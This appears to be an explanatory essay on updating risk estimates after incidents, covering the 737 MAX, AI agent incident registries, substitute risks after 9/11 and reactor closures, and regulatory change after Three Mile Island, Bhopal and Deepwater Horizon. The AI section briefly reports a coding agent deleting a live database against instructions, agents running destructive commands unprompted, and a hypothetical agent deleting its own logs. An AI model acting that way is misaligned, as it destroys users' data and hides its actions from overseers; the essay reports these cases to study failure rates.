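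However, the 3% depends on the assumption about pilots. If 1 pilot in 10 would fail to respond properly, instead of 1 in 100, the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 25%. A Boeing simulator test in 2012 had given good reason to doubt the assumption. One of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had needed a similar probability for a different risk analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got widely varying answers, and settled on 1 in 100.

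The FAA could also have compared its forecast with the crash that had already happened. Boeing had delivered about 240 MAX aircraft by then, and the FAA had certified the design about 20 months earlier. Even if all 240 had flown for the whole 20 months, the rate would be one crash in 400 aircraft-years, while the forecast was one in 9,400. The forecast could be right only if the first crash was very bad luck or the directive to pilots had made the aircraft more than 20 times safer. Either was possible, but the FAA needed evidence for one of them before relying on the forecast.

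The second crash made the forecast very hard to believe, because the same rough calculation gave only about a 1% chance of a crash by 10 March. Two days later, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis that put the fleet's risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline. An official noted that it suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, Shepardson reported for Reuters. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft, although regulators in China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had already grounded it. The FAA did the same the next day. A later government review found that the agency had delayed because it wanted more detailed data, not because managers had overruled their staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

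It is unclear how much the December forecast influenced the decision to keep flying. FAA staff presented it to a review board in Seattle, but the agency would not tell the House committee which senior officials had known about it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, he had told members of Congress that the first was a "one-off".

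Even a tenfold error would have left the forecast far above the FAA's threshold, so it was a good reason to redesign the software. But an error that size mattered a great deal when deciding whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime, so the forecast was a poor basis for allowing it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered, recommended that the FAA account for such uncertainty and have independent experts check its analyses of significant incidents. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method, and the agency declined to discuss the MAX calculation with the reviewers.

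Officials also had options short of grounding the aircraft, such as pausing deliveries. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the fleet by about 60%. A pause would at least have stopped the exposure from growing while Boeing worked on the software.

### Reading counts of AI incidents

The nuclear and aviation cases suggest three questions to ask before changing an estimate because of an incident:

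- How much exposure was there, in flights, reactor-years or tasks?
- Did the earlier analysis predict this kind of incident, and at about this rate?
- Have incidents become more frequent, or have people become more likely to report them?

Public records of AI incidents rarely show how much the systems were used. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. One deletion in 1,000 similar jobs would suggest a serious problem, while one in 100 million would suggest a very rare one. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents, including this one. They warn that people can't use the registry to estimate failure rates, because it doesn't include how much the agents are used.

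A company knows how many tasks its own agents do and how its monitoring has changed, and this information can reverse the conclusion drawn from incident counts. Suppose a company records 20 incidents one year and 60 the next, while its agents do five times as many tasks. The recorded rate per task has fallen by 40%. If a new monitor also catches twice the share of incidents that the old one did, the true rate has fallen by 70%. Someone who saw only the totals would think the agents had become three times as dangerous.

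Public databases have more complicated reporting problems. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, and several articles may describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. Editors decide by hand which reports describe the same incident. A count of reports therefore measures attention at least as much as frequency, and a single dramatic failure can produce a surge in reports. Counting incidents avoids the duplicates but still misses failures that nobody wrote about.

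The mix of sources also affects how harmful a technology looks. In the registry of agent incidents, Kumar and colleagues examined 336 cases in which a generative AI system had acted, and found that 24% had caused real harm. Most of the others were weaknesses that researchers had found or demonstrated before anyone was hurt. One security research website supplied 75 cases, none of which involved real harm. Without that website, the share of harmful cases would have been 31%, even though the agents would have been the same.

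The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Real harm occurred in 54% of the cases involving fully autonomous systems, but in only 8% of those involving assistants that act mainly at a user's request. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these figures don't separate its effect from the effect of how people found the cases. Most of the assistant cases came from researchers reporting weaknesses, while a majority of the fully autonomous cases came from real attacks and failures. The registry's 2026 records also stop on 5 September, so comparing them with all of 2025 would make 2026 look safer than it was.

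These databases are more useful for the second question, whether the analysis predicted the incident. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing something without being told to. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of AI agents, and found that in every test an attacker plants instructions for the agent to read. A developer that used only those tests could get a perfect score and still have an agent that deletes a customer's database unprompted. The first such deletion would show that the tests had missed a kind of failure, even if nobody knew how many tasks the agent had completed.

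## Re-ranking all the hazards after an incident

After managers revise their estimate for the hazard behind an incident, they still have to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on it. The answer depends on how much the same money could reduce the other hazards in the register, most of which haven't changed.

### What the next million would save

Suppose an incident raises a company's expected loss from hazard A from $2 million to $6 million a year, and spending another $1 million on A would remove 10% of that loss. Hazard B has never caused an incident, but its expected loss is $5 million a year, and the same $1 million would remove 30% of it. Spending the money on A would save $600,000 a year, while spending it on B would save $1.5 million. B should therefore get the money, even though A's expected loss is now larger.

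A would take priority over B if A's expected loss exceeded $15 million a year, if the million removed more than 25% of A's present loss, or if B's expected loss were really below $2 million. The last possibility is worth checking because no incident has tested the estimate of B's loss. A manager who distrusts that estimate can ask the engineers whether they might have overstated the loss by a factor of 2.5.

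An investigation can also change how much loss the company can prevent with the same money. Before the incident, the company may have known only that A was dangerous. If investigators then trace the failure to one type of valve, replacing those valves might remove 40% of A's annual loss for $1 million. That would save $2.4 million a year and put A first. Finding a cheap remedy can therefore be a better reason to move a hazard up the list than the incident itself.

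The order also changes as the company spends. If each additional million spent on B removes 30% of the remaining loss from B, the first four save $1.5 million, $1.05 million, $735,000 and about $515,000 a year. The fourth million would save more if spent on A. Spending $3 million on B and $1 million on A saves about $3.9 million a year, compared with $2.1 million if all $4 million goes to A.

### Driving instead of flying

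People who avoid one hazard often expose themselves to another, called a *substitute risk*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Passenger miles were 20% lower that October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) examined whether some of these people drove instead and died on the road.

In the eight months before the September 11 attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of 2000. From October to December, the increase was 2.8%. On rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving, the increase went from 1% to 5.2%. Fatal crashes exceeded the average for the previous five years in each of the 12 months from October 2001, then returned to normal when traffic did. Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 more people than usual died on the roads, about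 six times the 256 passengers who died on the four flights.

Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, according to figures Gigerenzer cites. Someone who drove 600 miles to avoid a flight therefore took roughly 50 times the risk. In October 2001 nobody knew whether more attacks would follow, but flying would have had to become more than about 50 times as dangerous for driving to be safer on that trip.

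Researchers disagree about how many people died this way. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and trends over time, and attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks. That is about 980 in three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure. They thought the eventual total might be as high as 2,300. Other researchers found no significant national increase in those three months, but did find one in the Northeast, where they suspected that stress had made people drive worse.

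*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to Gigerenzer's earlier work, raises the more basic objection that national totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown, or rule out another cause for the extra crashes. The large increase on rural interstates makes it more plausible that people drove instead of flying, but doesn't prove it. Even if they did, fear may not have been the only reason, since new security checks had made flying slower.

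People who avoid one hazard do not always turn to a worse one. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that highway traffic also fell and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests the reasons were that Spaniards relied less on cars, had better public transport and had lived with terrorism for decades. An organisation that restricts something after an incident should therefore find out what people are likely to do instead.

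### Reactor closures in Japan

Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, every nuclear reactor in Japan had stopped producing power. Electricity companies burned more imported fossil fuel, which cost more, so household electricity prices rose. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because they could no longer afford as much heating.

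One study of electricity prices after the Fukushima accident used monthly data from 21 large Japanese cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices rose much more in some regions than in others, partly because some had relied more on nuclear power. By the end of 2014, they were 38% higher in the Tokyo region than before the accident, but only 15% higher in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. A 10% price rise led households to use about 3% less electricity, with a larger response in winter than in summer. Freezing weather also killed more people when electricity was expensive, mainly through heart and circulatory disease.

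Neidell and colleagues attributed 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere responded the same way. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The evacuation estimate is a much broader count than the 44 deaths mentioned earlier.

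But the closures probably did not cause the whole price increase. Prices rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in those years. The comparison with Fukushima's death toll can also mislead, because closing other reactors could not prevent deaths that had already happened. A better comparison is with the accidents the closures might have prevented.

At Lévêque's estimated rate of one meltdown per 3,100 reactor-years, keeping about 50 reactors closed for four years (200 reactor-years) avoids roughly a 6% chance of a meltdown. If that meltdown would have killed 1,400 people, the closures saved about 90 lives on average. Even if the closures caused only half of the 1,280 deaths, a meltdown would have had to kill about 10,000 people for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

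This calculation leaves out displaced families and contaminated land, and it treats Japan's reactors as typical, which the accident had just given reason to doubt. In their working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell and colleagues concluded that halting nuclear power had done "more harm than good". In the journal version's more cautious conclusion, they omitted this claim and warned that another accident could be much worse.

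To avoid power shortages, the government also ran campaigns asking people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The Japan Times (2023) reported the paper's estimate as about 7,710 premature deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of electricity prices on deaths in hot weather, perhaps because the campaigns reduced summer electricity use more than prices did. Even with the reactors closed, the government might have prevented some of these deaths by urging elderly people to keep their air conditioning on, or by helping poorer households pay for heating.

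### Reactor closures in Germany

Germany had planned since about 2000 to close its reactors by 2022. In 2010 a new government extended their lives, in some cases into the 2030s. After Fukushima, the government took eight older reactors offline for testing, and within about two months it decided to close them permanently and return to a version of the original plan. The economic and environmental conditions for nuclear power in Germany itself had not changed.

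Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant data in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* to predict how much each plant would have produced without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2020 working paper had estimated about $12 billion a year, and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline from that version. The death toll deserves some caution because the cost estimate later fell.

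Ramana and Delumeau (2020) dispute the idea that closing reactors held back Germany's climate policy. They point out that Germany reduced both coal and nuclear power as renewable energy grew, and that its carbon dioxide emissions in 2019 were the lowest since the 1950s. BMK, the Austrian climate ministry, likewise argues that fossil-fuel generation fell more than nuclear generation.

Both sides can be right about the figures. Suppose new wind and solar plants produce 100 units of electricity, and the closed reactors used to produce 60. Coal power can then fall by 40 units, but it could have fallen by 100 with the reactors running. Jarvis and colleagues measure the equivalent of the 60 units of coal power that Germany could have avoided by keeping the reactors open, while Ramana and Delumeau measure the equivalent of the 40-unit fall. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened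 is the relevant one for deciding what to close first.

At Lévêque's rate, ten reactors would have a meltdown about once in 310 years. Spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year to prevent it would be worthwhile only if the meltdown cost roughly €900 billion to €2.5 trillion. Someone who expects a disaster on that scale, or thinks the oldest reactors were far more dangerous than average, could still defend closing them. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify closing the reactors.

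Stopping new projects can also create a substitute risk. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper, finds that the 1986 accident slowed the construction of nuclear plants, especially in democracies, and that countries therefore kept older, less safe plants running longer.

### The case for acting on the visible hazard

The allocation example assumes that managers have a fixed sum and can spend it where they like. After an incident, they may have a large sum for the hazard in the news and very little for anything else. Suppose the board will approve $4 million for A but only $1 million for a balanced plan. Spending $4 million on A saves about $2.1 million a year, while spending $1 million on B saves $1.5 million, so A is the better choice even though it saves less per dollar. If the board would approve $2 million for the balanced plan, spending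 it all on B would save about $2.6 million, and the balanced plan would again be the better choice.

The opportunity may also be brief. Americans' extra driving lasted about a year, and homeowners in Gallagher's study gradually let their flood insurance lapse. Governments can move fast while attention lasts. *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (2024) describes a coalition that reversed its own nuclear policy in less than a year. If that government had waited for a full comparison of energy hazards, the public might have lost interest before the comparison was ready.

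A strong response can also preserve public trust. If an airline responds to a crash by explaining that its money would save more lives elsewhere, passengers may reasonably wonder whether it cares about their safety. Losing their trust can lead to deaths if they drive instead. If reassuring measures had prevented a quarter of the deaths in Gigerenzer's estimate, they would have saved about 400 people, even if they had made flying no safer. But measures that make flying slower could also lead more people to drive. Gigerenzer recommends telling the public how the risks of driving and flying compare, which is cheap and causes no delays, though he accepts that facts won't change everyone's behaviour.

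These arguments are good reasons to accept new money for A and spend it quickly, but they are much weaker if the money comes from B's budget. In the original example, moving $1 million from B to A costs the company $900,000 a year in lost savings, and the attention has brought in no new money to offset that loss. Managers can often avoid choosing between A and B by spending new money on a measure that helps with several hazards. For instance, after an AI agent deletes a customer's database, a company could pay for tighter limits on what all its agents can delete, including agents that have never caused trouble.

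### A procedure for re-ranking

The first step is to fix the specific fault, such as the missing seals on Eastern's engines. This shouldn't wait for a new ranking, because the repair is usually cheap and well understood. If the repair takes months, as it did for the 737 MAX, a temporary stop may be justified even when a permanent one would not be. Managers should decide in advance what evidence would end the stop, or a pause for testing may become permanent without anyone comparing the alternatives.

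Next, staff search for the same weakness elsewhere, which they have to describe broadly enough to recognize in places unlike the one that failed. After Fukushima, for example, a search for any plant where a single flood could cut off all power would include inland reactors beside rivers, which a search for tsunami risk alone would miss. If an AI agent has deleted its own logs, the company should identify every agent with permission to delete its logs and check past logs for deletions that nobody noticed.

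The third step is to re-score every hazard in the register. Suppose the search finds that hazard C has the same weakness as A, although C has never caused an incident, and that hazard D is unaffected.

| Hazard | Expected yearly loss before | Expected yearly loss after | Share removed by next $1 million | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which caused the incident | $2 million | $6 million | 10% | $600,000 |
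| B, unaffected | $5 million | $5 million | 30% | $1.5 million |
| C, shares A's weakness | $1 million | $3 million | 40% | $1.2 million |
| D, unaffected | $4 million | $4 million | 5% | $200,000 |

The second million should go to C, even though C has the smallest expected loss. Without the search, C would have kept its old score, and A would have seemed a better use of the money. The register should record the finding that justified each changed score. If nobody can name a finding, the new score may reflect only hindsight bias or the attention the incident attracted.

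The new ranking should also include the risks that the planned response would create. Suppose an AI company decides that a person must approve every action its agents take. If each employee gets 500 requests a day, people may start approving them without reading them, which would slow the agents without making them much safer. Customers might also switch to a competitor's agent that asks for no approval. The company could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data.

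Finally, managers record what they took from other hazards to make the change. This is often staff time, which is easy to overlook because no budget changes. If six engineers leave a project on B for six months to work on A, and this delays B's saving of $1.5 million a year by six months, the company loses about $750,000. The entry should include that figure and the date the engineers will return, and B's owner should have a chance to object before they leave.

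## How accidents changed regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and oil

A company can re-rank its own hazards in a few weeks. But legislators or officials have to agree on a new law or regulation, and they may lose interest before they do. Some accidents have changed the rules for a whole industry within two years, while others, including some that killed far more people, changed very little.

### How harm becomes law

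In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why governments act on some problems and ignore others. He described three "streams" that usually run separately (summarised in Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that the government could solve. In the second, specialists develop proposals. The third is politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. Kingdon called this a policy window. These windows are brief, and people who miss one have to wait for the next.

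Kingdon also thought much depends on *policy entrepreneurs*, people who put a lot of time and money into getting a proposal adopted. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that these people try to show that a solution they already favour fits a problem that worries others, so they may have the solution years before the accident.

By 1937, most of the arguments over replacing the obsolete US drug law of 1906 had been settled, but Congress had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). Then more than 100 people died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. In 1938, Congress passed a new law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. If nobody had written the bill before the deaths, Congress might still have been arguing about it when the public lost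 interest.

Reform after an accident needs a ready-made proposal, but one written before the accident may not address the cause. A careful investigation can outlast the opportunity for reform (the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash in Tempe), which gives an advantage to whoever already has a draft.

Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, studied focusing events. He reserves the term for harms that are sudden, fairly rare and concentrated in one place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of them at almost the same time, which leaves companies and agencies little chance to prepare their own account. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, he found that more damage and more news coverage generally brought more political attention, but that the politics afterwards differed widely between earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear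 accidents. In Signé's summary, an event is more likely to open a policy window if the public already cares about the subject, the cause and the harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to campaign. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later criticised his early models for concentrating on the event and leaving out the state of policy proposals and politics at the time.

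### What predicts a change in the rules

Scholars often repeat the claim that crises produce regulation, but they test it less often. In *Recalibrating risk*, the conclusion to the book *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) compare the responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They mostly chose cases in which the rules changed, so their work is better evidence of what kind of change follows a crisis than of how often the rules change.

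*Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists features of a crisis that might shape the response to it. These include the number of people harmed, whether there is an identifiable victim or villain, how surprising the event was, and how close it seemed, geographically or technologically. Responses range from replacing officials to requiring more disclosure, tightening standards, raising penalties and reorganising agencies. Some governments make only cosmetic changes that leave the hazard as it was.

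The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 changed little in US nuclear regulation, partly because no US power company used the Soviet reactor's design. The NRC concluded that American plants already had protection against what went wrong. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may also have produced little regulatory change. Mass shootings have identifiable victims and villains and happen close to home, but organised groups strongly oppose new gun laws. Even so, Congress passed its first major gun law in almost 30 years in 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, so a response can still come after years without one.

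*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) casts doubt on the idea that disasters change legislators' minds. It compares how the same members of the US House of Representatives voted on bills linked to five disasters and on other environmental bills in the same year. On average, they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side on the bills linked to disasters. Kahn attributes this to differences between the bills. Sponsors of the disaster bills took the environmentalists' side in 73% of votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other environmental bills, and probably used the opportunity to propose stricter measures. Once Kahn accounted for the sponsor, the difference in members' votes almost disappeared.

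The average also hides large differences between disasters. Members were 15 points more likely to support the bills that followed Love Canal, where residents of Niagara Falls, New York, found they were living beside a toxic waste dump, but 27 points less likely to support those that followed Chernobyl. Kahn took his list of votes from an environmental group that usually left out nearly unanimous ones. His method could therefore miss a disaster that persuaded nearly the whole House, such as the 1989 grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, after which the House passed an oil-spill bill by 375 to 5.

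### What the Reactor Safety Study said about small leaks

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 killed nobody, but it changed US nuclear regulation far more than Chernobyl did. It also shows unusually well what an accident adds to existing knowledge, because the NRC already had an analysis of the hazard and a report of a near miss.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both regulated and promoted nuclear power, wanted the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years and $3 million on fault trees and event trees. The study's summary, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published, described the risks to the public as "comparatively small".

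Critics attacked that conclusion, and in 1977 the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" hid how uncertain the probabilities were. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and told its staff to use such methods cautiously. One official recalled that this had a chilling effect, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*.

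The argument was mostly about the total risk, but the study also ranked the ways an accident could happen. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks were much more likely and could lead to the same result, and that operator mistakes added significantly to the danger. Even if the NRC doubted every probability in the summary, it could still have asked whether operators knew how to handle a small leak.

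After the accident, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island calculated from the study that an accident like this should have been expected, since US plants had by then operated for more than 400 reactor-years. That conclusion is more plausible for the leak than for the damage that followed. The study put a meltdown at about once in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies only about a 2% chance of a meltdown within 400 reactor-years. The industry may have been unlucky, but more probably the study still underestimated how badly a small leak could go.

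### The valve failure at Davis-Besse

The near miss at the Davis-Besse plant on 24 September 1977 was a small leak of this kind. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the plant's reactor and also supplied the one at Three Mile Island.

The water level reading was misleading. In this type of reactor, operators judge how much water is in the whole cooling system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water with a cushion of steam above it. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank, so water surged up towards the opening and the level rose, even though the rest of the system was losing water and the pressure was falling. The operators apparently relied on the level, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

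After about 20 minutes, the operators closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. The event had no serious consequences, partly because the reactor happened to be at only 9% of full power.

Several people saw the danger. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, later testified that he had heard about the event on the day it happened. In November he circulated a memo suggesting that the company tell its customers about it. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, Kelly worked in the engineering department, while another department wrote the instructions for operators. A member of that department replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out fine. Devanney is openly scornful of the company and describes a turf war, but the reply also matches the ordinary reaction to near misses that Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments.

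In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran emergency cooling work at Babcock & Wilcox, sent a much stronger memo. The President's Commission quotes an internal memo from about this time warning that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the fuel would have been uncovered. An NRC official had pointed out in January that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, had separately worked out why the water level would rise as the pressure fell, and his analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety.

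None of these warnings reached the operators of other plants before the accident. Each warning went to people who could have passed it on but weren't required to decide by a set date whether to do so. The problem was not secrecy or a lack of expertise, since both the manufacturer and the regulator had investigated Davis-Besse. A notice telling operators to leave the emergency pumps on would have cost very little.

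### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open, as the one at Davis-Besse had.

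A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators assumed that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps came on automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise. They had learned to keep this tank from filling completely, because it would then have no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

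The leak went on for more than two hours. Much of the reactor's core was above the water for long periods and overheated badly. When engineers looked inside years later, about half of the core had melted. The President's Commission concluded that there would have been no damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The commission said that the operators had turned a minor incident into a major one, but it also reported problems with the control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some of the instruments they needed were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind, then jammed. The firm that designed the plant had recognised that too many alarms were dangerous but never fixed the problem, and an operator had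 complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978.

Only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped from the plant, compared with 7.5 million in the cooling system alone. But for several days officials gave confusing and sometimes contradictory accounts of the danger. The governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and well over 100,000 people left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. The commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, but they never did.

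### What changed in nuclear power

By the end of 1980 the NRC had issued a long list of requirements. Many of them corresponded closely to what investigators had found.

| What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|
| The light showed only the signal to the valve | Plants installed instruments that show whether the valve is open |
| Operators misread the kind of accident they had | New procedures tell them how to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they know the cause |
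| Training had not prepared them for a small leak | More practice on simulators, and an engineer on each shift to advise them |
| Too many alarms and badly placed instruments | Plants reviewed their control rooms and added displays of the most important readings |
| Warnings from Davis-Besse did not reach other plants | The NRC and the industry set up offices to study events and share the lessons |

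The NRC also expanded a programme, first authorised in 1977, under which its inspectors live near a plant and work there every day. Probabilistic risk assessment had failed to convince the public that reactors were safe, but it was useful for finding their weaknesses, and it regained support. The official inquiries recommended using it more, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

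In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear power companies founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect plants, identify precursors to accidents and share lessons between plants. The president of the company that owned Three Mile Island had told the commission that poor sharing of experience was one of the accident's most important lessons. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, notes that the industry also hoped to prevent further regulation. That motive isn't necessarily bad. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had an unusually strong reason to care whether its rivals were safe.

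INPO sends teams of experienced staff to grade each plant and gives the grade to the company's chief executive, but does not publish it. Keeping the grades private makes people franker with the inspectors, but the public can't tell whether INPO is being strict. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, problems continued despite years of criticism from INPO, until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO had more effect after the shutdown, when it put heavy pressure on the company and the top executives left.

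Nuclear plants came to report problems routinely. According to Carroll, a typical plant in the early 2000s formally identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which it would have ignored a decade earlier. He adds that the industry kept forgetting and relearning its lessons.

Public pressure faded much sooner. Kahn found that US congressional hearings mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in the 1979–1980 Congress but only three times in the 1987–1988 Congress. Newspaper coverage of the disasters he tracked had stopped after three years. In 1985 the NRC limited its own power to add requirements at existing plants by requiring most new ones to improve safety substantially and be worth their cost. By then the resident inspectors and INPO had permanent staff and budgets, and they continued after public attention faded.

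### Chemical safety after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people within days. Union Carbide also made the chemical in the United States, at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant released a different toxic cloud, which sent more than 100 people to hospital. By then much of the industry supported new rules, according to *Law and Disasters* (1986).

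Congress passed the first law in October 1986. It required companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they kept, report accidental releases and disclose their annual emissions of certain chemicals, which the public could look up in a new Toxics Release Inventory. It did not require companies to make their plants less likely to leak. Campaigners had already won "right-to-know" laws in several states, so disclosure was the proposal that was ready. Disclosure was also cheap. According to Kahn, the inventory cost $6.6 million in 2004, out of an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) budget of $8.4 billion.

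Rules on prevention took longer and came only after more deaths. An explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, and another at a nearby ARCO chemical plant killed 17 people in July 1990. That November, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to write a rule protecting workers from chemical accidents and the EPA to write one protecting people who live around the plants. The amendments also created the Chemical Safety Board, which was modelled on the NTSB and can investigate accidents but not punish companies.

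The rule protecting workers came out in 1992. The EPA missed its three-year deadline and finished its own rule in 1996, and companies had until June 1999 to comply. The Chemical Safety Board did not open until 1998 because it had no funding. By 1987, the response to Bhopal had produced only disclosure requirements, and the main prevention rules took effect between 7 and 15 years after the disaster. Public attention can't have lasted that long, but the EPA kept working on its rule, partly because the 1990 law obliged it to.

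In August 1999, within weeks of the EPA's compliance date, Congress restricted public access to companies' descriptions of their worst possible accidents because officials feared that terrorists would use them. This was the first significant retreat from public disclosure, which had once been the main response to Bhopal. Some of the people setting priorities now saw disclosure as a hazard.

In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August, and in January 2017, a week before he left office, the EPA published stricter rules. After an accident, companies would have to look for its root causes and hire outside auditors, and companies in some industries would also have to consider safer technology. The rules still did not cover ammonium nitrate,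 the chemical that exploded in West.

After that, changes to the rules followed elections more closely than accidents. Under President Trump, the EPA delayed the new rules in June 2017. A court overturned the delay in 2018, and the EPA then repealed most of the new prevention requirements in December 2019, arguing that accidents had become less common under the older rule and that the additions would cost too much. Under President Biden, the EPA restored and extended the requirements in March 2024, arguing that serious accidents were still too frequent. In March 2025, with Trump back in office, it announced that it would reconsider them. Most of the deadlines in the 2024 rule were not until 2027, so in 2026, 13 years after the explosion in West, companies still did not have to meet its main new requirements.

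The core of the 1996 rule stayed in force throughout. Companies had already paid to comply with it, so they had less to gain from its repeal than from stopping a rule that had not yet taken effect. The Chemical Safety Board also survived, although the White House proposed closing it in 2017 and 2025.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In May the US government suspended deepwater drilling and began to break up the agency that both collected money from oil companies and inspected them. It lifted the suspension in October.

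That month it also issued two sets of rules. One required independent checks of well designs and of blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The other required companies to run a formal safety management programme. Officials had proposed a weaker version of the safety management rule in June 2009, ten months before the blowout, so it was nearly ready. More detailed rules on controlling wells needed new work and were not finished until April 2016. The Trump administration relaxed parts of these rules in May 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them in 2023.

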